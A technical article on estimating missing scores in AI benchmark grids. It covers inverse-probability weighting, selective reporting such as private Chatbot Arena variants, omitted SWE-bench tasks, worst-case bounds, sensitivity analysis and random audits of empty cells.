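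The BenchPress results suggest that empty cells are harder to predict. In a test on 23 well-covered benchmarks, the median error was 4.7 points when BenchPress was given 20 scores from the column and 5.8 points when it was given five. Errors were also larger for models with few scores, low-scoring models and models with no close match in the grid. Sparse rows and columns contain a disproportionate share of the empty cells. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt likewise found that predictions get worse when the new model differs from earlier ones.

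The main test is in one respect harder than filling real gaps, because it hides half of each model's scores, while BenchPress can use all of them to predict a cell that was never run. The error on empty cells is probably still larger than 4.6 points, but nobody can tell how much larger without running some of them.

The way the test hides scores also matters. LongFact-Concepts and LongFact-Objects, two benchmarks of factual accuracy, have a correlation of 0.997. If the test hides a model's score on one, it will often leave the other visible. A developer that skipped one probably skipped both, so a cell that is actually empty may lack this nearly perfect predictor. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed every benchmark with a correlation of at least 0.85 with the target, predictions got worse, but removing all benchmarks on the same topic made no detectable difference. A more realistic test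 would hide scores in groups that resemble the real gaps.

Tests on reported cells may also overstate how well GPT-5.5 would predict empty ones. Given five similar models as examples, GPT-5.5 predicted hidden scores with a median error of 3.5 points when it could see the model and benchmark names, and 4.7 points when it couldn't. With the names visible, it may have recalled some of the published scores. Empty cells have no published scores to recall, so its advantage over BenchPress might shrink or disappear there.

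The grid has since become emptier. By late August 2026 the raw version had 283 models and 712 benchmarks, with 4.3% of its cells filled. The filtered version had 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with 15.0% filled. The median error on hidden scores nevertheless fell slightly, to 4.4 points. The test can't show whether predictions for the filtered version's 27,732 empty cells got better or worse.

### Reweighting the held-out error

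Inverse-probability weighting can correct part of this problem without changing the fit. To estimate the average error on the empty cells, give the error on each hidden score a weight of

(1 − π) / π

where π is again the cell's observation probability. A cell holds a score with probability π and then counts (1 − π)/π times. On average it counts 1 − π times, which is its chance of being empty.

Suppose a grid has 10,000 cells of two types.

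| Type of cell | Cells | Chance of a score | Scores | Empty cells | Average error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular pairs | 2,000 | 70% | 1,400 | 600 | 4 | 0.43 |
| Other pairs | 8,000 | 12.5% | 1,000 | 7,000 | 8 | 7 |

If the analyst hides scores at random, the unweighted average error is about 5.7 points, but the true average over the empty cells is 7.7 points. With the weights, the 1,400 popular scores count as 600 cells and the other 1,000 count as 7,000, so the weighted average is also 7.7. The weighted average is less precise, because the 2,400 scores have an effective sample size of about 1,170 by Kish's formula. For a median error like the one Zeng and Papailiopoulos report, the analyst would sort the errors and find the value below which half of the total weight lies.

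On a real grid, the analyst would have to estimate each cell's probability of being reported, for example by logistic regression on release dates, provider and benchmark type. The weighted error would then be right only if reported and empty cells with the same traits were equally hard to predict. It would be wrong if developers had withheld surprisingly bad results, since a low-rank fit predicts those scores worst.

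The weights also can't represent cells that had no chance of being scored, such as those for other companies' models on OpenAI's internal test, and they don't change the other scores in a row. If most hidden cells have a closely related score in their row and most truly empty cells don't, the weighted error will still be too low.

Even a correct estimate of this error would be relative to published scores, which may differ from the results of a new run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeating a test with identical prompts can change a score by one to three points, and that different testing software can change it by more than five. They also warn that developers' scores may be too high compared with independent tests. BenchPress predicts the likely published score, including any such bias.

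### Other methods for the same gaps

In *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, Smola (2026) treats each AI model's standardized scores as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution. Smola predicts a missing score by taking its expected value given the model's other scores. This requires the correlation between every pair of benchmarks, which Smola estimates in one of two ways.

The simpler method computes each correlation from the models that have both scores. The result can be inaccurate even when the data are MAR. If a laboratory runs the agent-task benchmark only on models that score at least 50 in mathematics, the calculation excludes all the weaker models. The remaining mathematics scores are more alike, which usually makes the computed correlation weaker than the correlation across all models.

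The other way is expectation maximization (EM). It starts with a guess at the means and correlations, then uses them to compute the expected value of each missing score and its uncertainty. It re-estimates the means and correlations from the completed table, allowing for that uncertainty, and repeats until the estimates settle. The aim is to maximize the likelihood of the observed scores, so by Rubin's argument EM needs no weights if the data are MAR and the normal model is right. Smola reports that tests reject normality for most benchmarks, but notes that the best linear prediction depends only on the true means and correlations. But estimating those from an uneven grid still relies on the normal model.

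Sparse grids also provide little data for this method. Smola used an earlier version of the BenchPress grid, with 83 models, 49 benchmarks and about 1,400 scores. The benchmarks form 1,176 pairs, and Smola concludes that too few models have scores on both benchmarks in a pair to estimate the correlations well. In Smola's tests, low-rank completion was not significantly better than the normal model at predicting scores from a well-chosen set of benchmarks.

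The Epoch Capabilities Index summarizes each AI model in one number, using the method of Ho and colleagues. Empty cells add nothing to the fit, which is reasonable if one number is enough to describe a model's capability. But the errors in Ho and colleagues' fit differed by provider, and so does the choice of benchmarks. If a company's models are unusually good at coding and it reports mostly coding tests, a single-number fit will overrate their general capability. Weights could reduce this bias if the company also reported some other tests, while a second capability number would address its cause.

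Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, train a neural network called MatrixFormer to fill gaps in grids, using more than a million artificial grids with known values. Some of these have random gaps, and in others the chance of a gap can depend on the missing value itself. The network then fills a real grid without further training. When it predicted benchmark scores from 15 chosen benchmarks, it did better than a standard regression method on the two sparser grids and worse on the two fuller ones.

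Training the network on artificial grids in which a score's chance of being missing depends on its value might teach it to correct for selective reporting. But we can't tell from the observed scores how selective the reporting was, so the correction would depend on the kinds of selection used in the artificial grids. If developers select scores differently, the network could make the wrong adjustment.

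Helm and colleagues use the AI models' answers as well as their scores, so they can compare two models that have answered different questions. This helped most when data were scarce. With ten models and results on about a fifth of the tasks, the average error on missing scores fell from 0.208 with low-rank completion to 0.171 on one collection of benchmarks, and from 0.144 to 0.108 on another.

Helm and colleagues created the gaps by deleting results at random from complete grids, so the hidden cells are a fair sample of those grids but not of public data. Their second grid, with 45 models and 16 tasks, comes from Every Eval Ever, a public collection covering 165 models and 36 benchmarks. In the full collection, only 15% of model-benchmark pairs have results, and 59% of pairs of models have no benchmark in common.

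Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried twelve prediction methods, each with seven ways of transforming the scores, but none used inverse-probability weights, so their comparison doesn't show whether weights would improve the predictions. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt used a weighted correction for questions within a single benchmark, but they had drawn the questions themselves and knew the probability of drawing each one.

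If two hidden factors describe the grid, weighting would probably improve BenchPress's predictions only slightly, judging by Xiong and Pelger's simulations. Hiding reported scores and predicting them would be a poor test of this, because the hidden scores would come from the same popular cells as the training data, as in the MovieLens test of Chen and colleagues. The unweighted fit could score better on such a test even if the weighted fit were better on the cells nobody ran.

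## Results and test items that developers leave out

Some cells are empty even though somebody ran the test. A developer can look at a score and decide not to publish it, or test several versions of a model and publish only the best result. Evaluators also drop individual test items when an AI model refuses to answer or a server fails. Weights can correct for some dropped items, because similar items can represent them, but they can't correct a score that a developer published because it was the highest of several.

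### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, the voting site described earlier. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model under aliases, and that the site published a score only for the version they released. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, tested just before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Meta had another 16 on the site's vision leaderboard, for a total of 43. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories. Most of them work at Cohere, a competing developer, and they say they began the study because the site seemed to show Cohere's models too rarely.

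"The Leaderboard Illusion" had no access to the private variants' scores, so it ran a small experiment on Chatbot Arena. It entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different late versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the site, first responded that it publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, objected that this skips over the main problem, which is that developers can choose what to release by looking at the scores. Arena later replied that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the scores don't show a real difference. That is correct, but because the copies are identical, the whole 17-point gap is luck,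 and a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from it.

Arena also denied that the policy was secret or favored large companies. It said it had published its rules in March 2024, that any provider may test as many variants as the site has room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine models before release in 2025. These points concern fairness between developers, but the published scores would be biased even if every developer had the same opportunity to test variants.

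Singh and colleagues found that the site itself also causes gaps. It had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Each retirement adds to the pairs of models that are never compared, and inverse-probability weights can't account for those pairs.

### The highest of several scores

Suppose a developer tests N equally good variants and publishes the highest score. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the published score is too high by an average of

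excess in standard errors = ∫ z × N × φ(z) × Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

where φ and Φ are again the normal density and cumulative distribution. For ten variants, the excess is 1.54 standard errors. The last two columns below convert it into Arena points, assuming that each variant has 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents of known strength. The standard error is then about 6.3 points.

| Equal variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess in points | After 2,000 more votes on the winner |
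|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 6 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 | 8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 9 |

If a developer tested ten variants, each with a true score of 1,200, and published only the highest result, it would publish 1,210 on average. That would place it ahead of a rival that tested a single model with a true score of 1,205.

Arena estimates an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the table's 14. Singh and colleagues report much larger but inconsistent figures from a simulation. In one passage, testing ten variants adds about 100 points, and in another, testing twenty adds about 50. The variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first figure and 27 to produce the second. Arena objects that the simulation's spread was an arbitrary choice, and this objection seems right.

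Arena also argues that private testing helps developers find their best model, which is a real improvement. This is partly true. Suppose the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and each measured score has a standard error of 10. The highest-scoring of ten variants then scores about 28 points above the average variant, with about 19 points coming from a real advantage and 9 from luck.

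New votes after release only gradually reduce the excess that luck adds to the chosen variant's score, because Arena has counted votes from the start of private testing toward the published score. If a developer chooses a variant after it has 3,000 votes and it then receives 2,000 more, 60% of the excess remains (last column of the table). Arena said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 new votes. Basing the published score only on votes cast after the developer made its choice would remove the excess at once.

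If the target average covers only released models, the other nine variants don't belong in it, so their unpublished scores aren't the problem. The released model's cell is full, so its observation probability and weight are both 1, and the weighted estimate contains the same excess as the unweighted one. If the cell instead had a weight of 5 because the developer rarely reports anything, its error would count five times.

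An analyst could instead give each of ten equal variants its own cell, with nine of the ten scores missing. The scores would then be missing not at random (MNAR), because a score appears only if it is the highest. In principle, the analyst could weight each score by the inverse of its chance of being the highest. But a score one standard error below the true value has only about a 1 in 16 million chance of being higher than the other nine, so the data would almost never contain the scores that need the largest weights. The analyst would also need to know the true value to calculate that chance.

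Subtracting the expected excess would be simpler, but it requires knowing the number of variants and the spread of their scores, which developers seldom disclose. It also requires some judgment about how much the variants really differ.

The same problem can affect ordinary benchmarks, because scores vary from run to run. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high. A low-rank fit won't reliably detect this. If a developer publishes its best run on every benchmark, all the scores in the row are too high, and the fit will overestimate the model's ability. If the developer does this on only one benchmark, the model's other scores may predict a lower result, but a gap of 1.5 points is well within the fit's normal error.

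### Who reports scores and who checks them

Some leaderboards keep only the best results even when researchers have published the others. *METALEAD* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) recorded all 3,568 experimental results in 43 machine-learning papers. An earlier dataset based on the same papers had kept 295. Several datasets that keep only the best results come from Papers with Code, the site whose scores Howe analyzed. Anyone compiling a benchmark grid can recover the omitted results from the papers instead of using weights to correct for their absence, but this doesn't work for results that researchers never wrote up.

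*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared format and public database for evaluation results. In May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Even if every result belonged to a different cell, they would fill only about 0.4% of the grid of models and benchmarks. Each record can show whether the developer or someone else ran the test. But the database contains only results that somebody has published or contributed, so it can't show how many runs a developer discarded.

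*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combines these records with information about the models and benchmarks. It covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and 49,865 of the 3.7 million possible model-benchmark pairs have a result. Of the pairs with a result, 98.2% have results from only one party.

Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases where several organizations had reported the same metric, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. Different test setups can explain much of these differences. Batzner and colleagues report that, for example, Meta's LLaMA 65B scored 63.7 on the knowledge test MMLU with one piece of testing software and 48.8 with another. A higher score from a developer than from an outside evaluator is therefore weak evidence of selective reporting, unless both used the same setup.

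Developers also publish little about their setups. For 180 pairs that both a developer and an outside party had reported, outside parties filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat the test, and developers filled in none. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems from 0 to 2 for how fully they described the process. The reports averaged 0.35 on the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. An analyst would want these details to work out why some results appear and others don't.

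Selective reporting by developers is probably a smaller problem in these large databases than in grids of leading models. By November 2026, the website of the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards* attributed 8% of its 134,652 results to developers and the rest to outside parties. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's grid, about half of the scores seem to come from the model's own developer. The share also varies by subject. Reuel and colleagues found that developers were the only source of results for 15.1% of pairs on agent benchmarks, compared with 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

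An outside evaluator who runs the same tests on every model has less reason to hide a bad score. Gaps in those results are more likely to depend on cost, release date or access, so weights based on these traits are more credible. The weights can't correct for results that a developer withheld because they were bad, but outside results can help correct for those by serving as pivot columns in the method of Sportisse and colleagues.

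### Four ways to treat missing items

A published score can also hide gaps, because evaluators don't always get a usable answer to every item. Whether an item without a usable answer counts as missing depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

| What happened | Is the result missing? | Can weights correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI model refused to answer | Usually not, since a refusal is a result | They aren't needed |
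| The AI model ran out of time | Not if the time limit is part of the test | Otherwise, if similar items that finished are equally hard |
| The provider's server failed | Yes | Yes, if failures are unrelated to the answers among similar items |
| The grading software couldn't read the answer | Yes, but someone can regrade it | Yes, if unreadable answers are right as often as similar readable ones |
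| The task wouldn't run on the evaluator's computers | Yes, for every model tested there | Only if other tasks can stand in for it |

A refusal normally counts as a wrong answer on a mathematics test, but it may be the right answer on a safety test. In both cases the evaluator has observed the model's response. If the evaluator drops refusals, the score measures how often the model succeeds when it doesn't refuse, rather than how often it succeeds overall.

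When results are truly missing, an evaluator can drop the items, count them as wrong, weight the rest or calculate a range of possible scores. Suppose a benchmark has 500 short tasks and 500 long ones. Because of server failures, the model returns answers for only 480 short tasks and 320 long ones. It gets 432 of those short tasks and 160 of those long ones right.

| Treatment | Accuracy | What it assumes about the missing tasks |
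|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 74.0% | The model would do as well as on all observed tasks |
| Count them as wrong | 59.2% | The model would fail every one |
| Weight by task length | 70.0% | The model would do as well as on observed tasks of the same length |
| Calculate a range | 59.2% to 79.2% | Nothing |

Weighting corrects for the shortage of long tasks. But servers may cut off requests that take too long, and a model may take longest on problems it can't solve. The missing long tasks would then be harder than the observed ones, and the true accuracy would be below 70%.

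### The comparison in MIRROR

Wang (2026) applied all four treatments to real data in *MIRROR*, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can identify their own weaknesses and act accordingly. In its main experiment, 16 models did two-part tasks, with each part drawing on a different domain, such as arithmetic or social reasoning. Wang classed a domain as weak for a model if the model's earlier accuracy there was below its own median.

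The outcome is the confident failure rate:

confident failure rate = weak-domain components that the model answered wrongly on its own / all weak-domain components

Handing the component to a tool or declining to answer doesn't count as a failure. Wang compared the failure rate under two conditions. In the first, the model decided for itself whether to answer. In the second, an outside program used the model's earlier scores to decide when the model had to hand the component over. The result is the percentage reduction from the first rate to the second, not an accuracy score.

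In the data that Wang used for this comparison, calls to the providers' servers failed for 28% of the components, leaving those results missing. The dataset's documentation gives a failure rate of only about 3–4% of trial records, perhaps because it counts different records.

| Treatment | Failure rate, model decides | Failure rate, program decides | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop missing results | 64.5% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
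| Count them as failures | 70.6% | 34.9% | 55.5% |
| Inverse-probability weighting | 64.6% | 18.9% | 72.9% |
| Range if missingness depends on the result | – | – | 12.3% to 77.8% |

The reductions don't exactly match the average rates beside them, presumably because Wang calculated a reduction for each model and then averaged them. The paper's main text also gives slightly different figures for the first three treatments (73.5%, 55.9% and 73.5%).

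Counting missing results as failures greatly shrinks the relative reduction because it raises the higher failure rate by only about a tenth but nearly doubles the lower one. The reduction would be even smaller if the missing results were mostly successes when the model decided and mostly failures when the program did, so this treatment isn't the worst case, although Wang calls it conservative. The range allows for such differences, which is why it extends down to 12.3%. Wang describes the range as based on a moderate departure from missing at random (MAR), so a stronger departure would presumably widen it.

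Weighting made almost no difference, although Wang's tests rejected the hypothesis that the results were missing completely at random (MCAR). To see how both can be true, let π be each component's observation probability. In a large sample,

unweighted rate − weighted rate = covariance of π with the outcome / average π

Weights therefore change the estimate only if the components that are more likely to be missing also have a different failure rate. Suppose half of the components have a 90% chance of being observed and half have a 54% chance. A test would easily reject MCAR. But if the failure rates in the two halves are 64% and 65%, the unweighted rate is 64.4% and the weighted rate is 64.5%. Even with failure rates of 55% and 74%, the two estimates would differ by only 2.4 percentage points.

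Averaging over models may also have reduced the effect. If server failures depended mainly on which model Wang was testing, all of a model's results would have had similar weights, which cancel out in that model's own rate.

The missing results could still have biased the findings, even though the weighted and unweighted results agree. Wang estimated the weights from recorded traits such as the model, domain and difficulty, so they can't show whether calls failed more often when the model was about to give a wrong answer. Most of the models ran on a free service, where heavy traffic could cause failures unrelated to the answers. But if long, confused answers caused some of the failures, the 72.9% figure could be too high or too low, depending on which condition they affected more.

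Wang also left out one model because every call to it failed and another because its provider withdrew it partway through. Weighting can't correct for either omission, and treating the 16 remaining models as representative of the missing two is an assumption.

### Whole scenarios missing from SlopBench

The missing outputs in *SlopBench*, a test of repetitive AI writing, are concentrated in a few places. The benchmark calls for ten outputs from each model in each of 112 writing scenarios. GPT-5.6 Luna lacks 77 of its 270 workplace-chat outputs, including all 60 from six scenarios. Muse Spark 1.1 lacks 140 outputs, including all 50 from five essay scenarios. The benchmark averages the available outputs, with no penalty for missing ones.

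Weights work well for a scenario that is missing only some of its outputs. If a model has eight of its ten outputs, giving each a weight of 10/8 restores the scenario's share of the total. This assumes that the two failed calls would have produced writing similar to that of the other eight.

When a model has no outputs for a scenario, there is nothing to weight. Giving more weight to Luna's other 21 chat scenarios assumes that they resemble the missing six, but scenarios can differ a lot. In one email scenario, 78% of all outputs began with the same five words, while the median across scenarios was 20%.

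The other 17 models' outputs can help estimate how the six missing scenarios affect Luna's chat score. If those models scored 5 points higher, on average, on the missing scenarios than on the remaining 21, Luna's score would probably be about 1.1 points too low (6/27 × 5 ≈ 1.1). This assumes that the difference in difficulty is the same for every model. A low-rank fit can relax that assumption by letting some models find particular kinds of scenario harder than others do.

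### The omitted tasks in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI models can fix real software problems. It has 500 tasks, but developers don't always run all of them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reported a score of 74.9% for GPT-5 on 477 tasks. OpenAI listed the 23 tasks it left out. In one note in the announcement, it said it omitted them because their solutions did not reliably pass on its computers, and in another, because the problems could not run there.

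A score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means that GPT-5 solved about 357. Its score on the full benchmark would be 357/500, or 71.4%, if it failed all 23 omitted tasks, and 380/500, or 76.0%, if it solved them all. The true value must lie in this range, apart from variation between runs.

OpenAI's older model o3 scored 69.1% on the same 477 tasks. Its score on all 500 would be between 65.9% and 70.5%, so GPT-5 leads by at least 0.9 points whatever the results on the omitted tasks. A comparison with another company's model is less certain. If a rival scored 75.5% on all 500 tasks, it would appear to beat GPT-5's 74.9%, but GPT-5's full score could be higher or lower than the rival's.

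Developers have fairly often left out test items, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks, though its later releases used all 500, and Epoch AI itself uses 484. Typical problems include tests that need network access and incompatible software versions. Scores under the same benchmark name therefore estimate averages over different sets of tasks. A grid that puts them in one column ignores this difference, which can change a score by several points.

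These omissions are less suspicious than a withheld result, because OpenAI left out the same tasks for every model and named them. But weighting can't correct for them without a further assumption, since the omitted tasks had no chance of appearing in OpenAI's results. Seven of the 23 omitted tasks come from the plotting library Matplotlib. An analyst with GPT-5's result on each remaining task could give the other Matplotlib results more weight, assuming that the omitted tasks were about as hard. It would be better to run GPT-5 on the 23 tasks in an environment where they work, which Anthropic's later tests show is possible.

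Dropping tasks after seeing the results is riskier. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3 did not consistently solve. Some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, so it makes sense to look for flawed tasks among the failures. But removing only the flawed tasks a model failed would bias its score upward, because the flawed tasks it passed would remain. OpenAI avoided this by abandoning the benchmark instead of rescoring it.

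Weights can correct this kind of omission if auditors choose some of the tasks at random. Suppose a model solves 350 of 500 tasks, and auditors find that 60 of the 150 tasks it failed are flawed. Dropping those 60 raises the score from 70% to 79.5%. If the auditors also check 50 randomly chosen solved tasks and find 5 flawed ones, each of the 5 gets a weight of 350/50 = 7, so an estimated 35 solved tasks are flawed. Dropping these as well leaves 315 solved tasks out of 405 valid ones, or 77.8%.

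## Bounds, sensitivity analysis and random audits

Checking 50 solved tasks was enough to correct the SWE-bench score in the last example because the auditors chose the tasks at random. Published benchmark grids rarely include a random sample, and if developers withhold scores because they are low, an analyst can't estimate the observation probabilities from the published data. The analyst can still calculate which answers are possible, and how strong the selection would have to be to overturn a conclusion. An evaluator with funding can also run a random sample of the empty cells.

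### Worst-case bounds

The grid of Zeng and Papailiopoulos has 2,604 published scores and 8,568 empty cells, so 76.7% of it is empty. Suppose the published scores average 60 on a scale from 0 to 100. If every empty cell would score 0, the grid mean is 0.233 × 60 = 14.0. If every empty cell would score 100, the mean is 14.0 + 76.7 = 90.7.

Economists call these Manski bounds, after Charles Manski. They need no assumption about why scores are missing. The same calculation gave the range of 71.4% to 76.0% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, which was narrow because only 23 of 500 tasks were missing. The width equals the missing share times the length of the scale, so a larger grid with the same share of empty cells has equally wide bounds.

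Bounding missing scores requires a scale with a fixed minimum and maximum. A rating on the programming-contest site Codeforces has no maximum, so a missing rating has no upper bound. Excluding cells that can't hold a score narrows the range only a little. If 1,000 of the empty cells pair text-only models with image tests, excluding them leaves a range of 15.4 to 89.8.

Bounds for individual AI models can be too wide to rank them. If model E averages 74 on the 40 benchmarks where it has scores, out of 133, and model F averages 67 on the 100 where it has scores, then E's average across all 133 could be anywhere from 22.3 to 92.2, and F's from 50.4 to 75.2.

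### Assumptions that narrow the range

Suppose that a low-rank fit predicts an average of 55 for the empty cells.

| Assumption about the empty cells | Lowest grid mean | Highest grid mean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | 90.7 |
| They average no higher than the published scores | 14.0 | 60.0 |
| They average no higher than predicted | 14.0 | 56.2 |
| They average between 0 and 15 points below the predictions | 44.7 | 56.2 |
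| Developers withheld at most 10% of them, and the rest average as predicted | 51.9 | 59.6 |
| The same, and the withheld scores are no better than predicted | 51.9 | 56.2 |

The assumption that withheld scores are no better than predicted makes sense if developers hide embarrassing results. It could be wrong for tests of dangerous abilities, since a developer might not want to publish a high score on a hacking test. Howe's estimates of the direction of selection also differed between tasks, although most of those fits failed.

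The assumption lowers only the upper end of the range. Knowing that developers withheld few scores helps much more, because the other empty cells are then tests that nobody ran, and a low-rank fit is more likely to be right on average for those. But the 10% in the table is invented, and it can't be estimated from published scores.

Some assumptions apply to single cells. If a developer's older AI model scored 40 on a test and its newest one scored 70, an analyst might assume that the version released between them would score between 40 and 70. This assumption narrows the range of possible scores for that cell from 100 points to 30, but it fails if the middle version was worse at that kind of task than its predecessor.

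### Letting the missing scores fall below the predictions

A sensitivity analysis varies an assumption that the data can't test and shows how the answer changes. Let d be the number of points by which the empty cells fall short of their predictions, on average. Then

grid mean = 0.233 × 60 + 0.767 × (55 − d) = 56.2 − 0.767d

The plausibility of a d of 5 or 10 is easier to judge if we convert d into odds, meaning the chance that a developer reports a score divided by the chance that it doesn't. The odds show what each value implies about developers' behavior.

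In the earlier example of 100 weak AI models, developers reported 15 scores of 50 and five scores of 30, and the other 80 scores were missing. If the odds of reporting a 50 are r times the odds of reporting a 30, the ratio of 50s to 30s among the missing scores is 15/5 divided by r.

| r | Missing 50s | Missing 30s | Mean of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 45 |
| 3.86 | 35 | 45 | 40 |
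| 10 | 18.5 | 61.5 | 36.7 |

In that example, the middle row is the true one, and it gives the correct weights, 3.3 for each reported 50 and 10 for each reported 30. So an analyst who picks r can compute inverse-probability weights that account for selection on the score itself.

For continuous scores, assume that the odds of a report are proportional to exp(γ × score). By Bayes' rule, among cells with the same prediction,

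density of missing scores ∝ density of reported scores × exp(−γ × score)

If the reported scores are normally distributed around the prediction with standard deviation σ, the missing scores have the same standard deviation and a mean γσ² lower, so d = γσ². The next table uses σ = 8, which roughly matches the 27-point width of BenchPress's 90% prediction intervals.

| d | Grid mean | Factor by which the odds of a report rise for a score 10 points higher |
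|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 52.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 48.5 | 4.8 |
| 20 | 40.8 | 23 |

A d of 20 would require extreme selection across the whole grid, including the cells that are empty because of cost or timing.

Heckman's correlation ρ, between the unrecorded influences on a score and those on its reporting, can also serve as the sensitivity parameter. An analyst who has no reporting instrument can report the answer for several assumed values of ρ instead of estimating it. If every cell has a 23.3% chance of being reported and the unrecorded influences on scores have a standard deviation of 8, missing scores average 1.71 × ρ × 8 points below comparable reported ones. The gap is 6.8 points for ρ = 0.5 and 13.7 points for ρ = 1, the most this model allows.

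### The shortfall that reverses a ranking

Readers of a leaderboard mostly want to know whether the order would survive. Suppose a low-rank fit fills in the missing scores of E and F and gives E an average of 68 and F an average of 65. E has 93 empty cells and F has 33, so if both fall short of their predictions by d,

E's lead = 3 − (93/133 − 33/133) × d

E's lead over F disappears at d = 6.7, or at d = 4.3 if only E's developer is selective. A leaderboard could include a note beside the two models that E leads unless its unpublished scores average more than 4.3 points below their predictions. If E and F had the same number of empty cells, a shortfall common to both would never change their order.

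Since d is an average over all of a model's empty cells, a few withheld results matter only if they are far below their predicted values. E's missing scores would have to fall short of their predictions by 3 × 133 = 399 points in total. If E's developer withheld nine scores and the other 84 empty cells average as predicted, those nine would have to be about 44 points below prediction on average, which is hard to believe. If it withheld 40, they would have to be only about 10 points below prediction on average.

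Wang's range for the missing results in MIRROR was also a sensitivity analysis, but its width depends on how strong a departure from missing at random (MAR) Wang chose to allow. Reporting a reversal point, the shortfall at which the conclusion would reverse, doesn't require that choice. Readers can then judge whether a shortfall that large is likely.

### Running a random sample of the empty cells

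If an evaluator draws 100 of the 8,568 empty cells at random and runs them, each empty cell has a known 1.17% chance of selection. Each audited score gets a weight of 85.68 and each published score a weight of 1, so the weights add up to the full 11,172 cells. It no longer matters why some cells were published and others weren't, because the audit samples the empty cells directly.

If scores in the empty cells have a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean of 100 audited scores has a standard error of 20/√100 = 2.0 points. The empty cells are 76.7% of the grid, so the standard error of the grid mean is about 1.5 points. A 95% interval is therefore about 6 points wide, compared with 76.7 points for the worst-case range. The costs below again assume $500 per cell.

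| Cells audited | Standard error, empty cells | Standard error, grid | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.0 | 3.1 | $12,500 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.5 | $50,000 |
| 400 | 1.0 | 0.7 | $200,000 |

Comparing each audited score with its prediction, as the doubly robust estimator does, makes the audit more precise. The comparison also provides an estimate of d, for which the sensitivity analysis could only assume values. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 8 points, 100 audited cells estimate d with a standard error of 0.8. If the audited scores average 4 points below their predictions, the estimated grid mean is 56.2 − 0.767 × 4 = 53.1, with a standard error of 0.6.

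The audit has to measure the same thing as the published scores. An auditor whose setup gives lower scores than the developers' setups would find a shortfall even if nobody had withheld any scores. This mismatch is more likely with Zeng and Papailiopoulos's grid because, when a cell has several published values, they choose the one from the developer's release announcement over any leaderboard's. They also record the settings behind each score, including the reasoning effort, prompt style and tool use, which an auditor could copy. The auditor should also rerun a random sample of the published cells. The average difference between the old and new scores would show how much of the apparent shortfall comes from the setup or from developers publishing their best runs.

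### Two-phase sampling

Hansen and Hurwitz proposed much the same design for postal surveys in 1946. They suggested mailing questionnaires to everyone in the sample, then sending interviewers to a random subset of the people who didn't reply. Statisticians call this two-phase sampling. In a benchmark grid, the first phase is everything already available, including the published scores, the mask, and a prediction for every empty cell, and the second phase is the audit.

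First-phase information can also show which cells to sample more heavily. A missing score looks more suspicious if the developer reported that benchmark for all its earlier AI models. Suppose 1,000 empty cells fit this description and their true scores average 15 points below the predictions, while the other empty cells match their predictions on average.

| Empty cells | Number | Standard deviation of errors | Cells audited | Weight |
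|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer usually reports this benchmark | 1,000 | 20 | 31 | 32.3 |
| All others | 7,568 | 6 | 69 | 109.7 |

This split makes each group's share of the audit proportional to its number of cells times its standard deviation, which minimizes the standard error when every run costs the same. The plain average of the 100 errors would be about −4.7 points, because the audit deliberately oversampled suspicious cells. Weighting gives the correct average, −1.75 points, with a standard error of 0.76. A simple random sample would need about 175 cells to match that standard error.

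A hundred cells spread over 84 AI models give about one per model, which is too few to settle any single ranking. To compare models E and F, the auditor could run 30 of E's 93 empty cells and 15 of F's 33. If the prediction errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the difference between the two models' averages is about 0.9 points, small enough to test a three-point lead.

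### Sampled cells that nobody can run

Some sampled cells will stay empty because a provider has retired the AI model or a developer refuses access. Replacing them with cells that are easier to run would undermine the random selection. It is better to report them as missing and calculate bounds for them alone.

Suppose the auditor can run only 85 of 100 sampled cells, and they average 51. If the other 15 could score anything from 0 to 100, the grid mean would be between 47.2 and 58.7, ignoring sampling error. If those 15 average no more than their predicted 55, the upper bound falls to 53.6. The audit therefore keeps most of its benefit even when some sampled cells can't be run.

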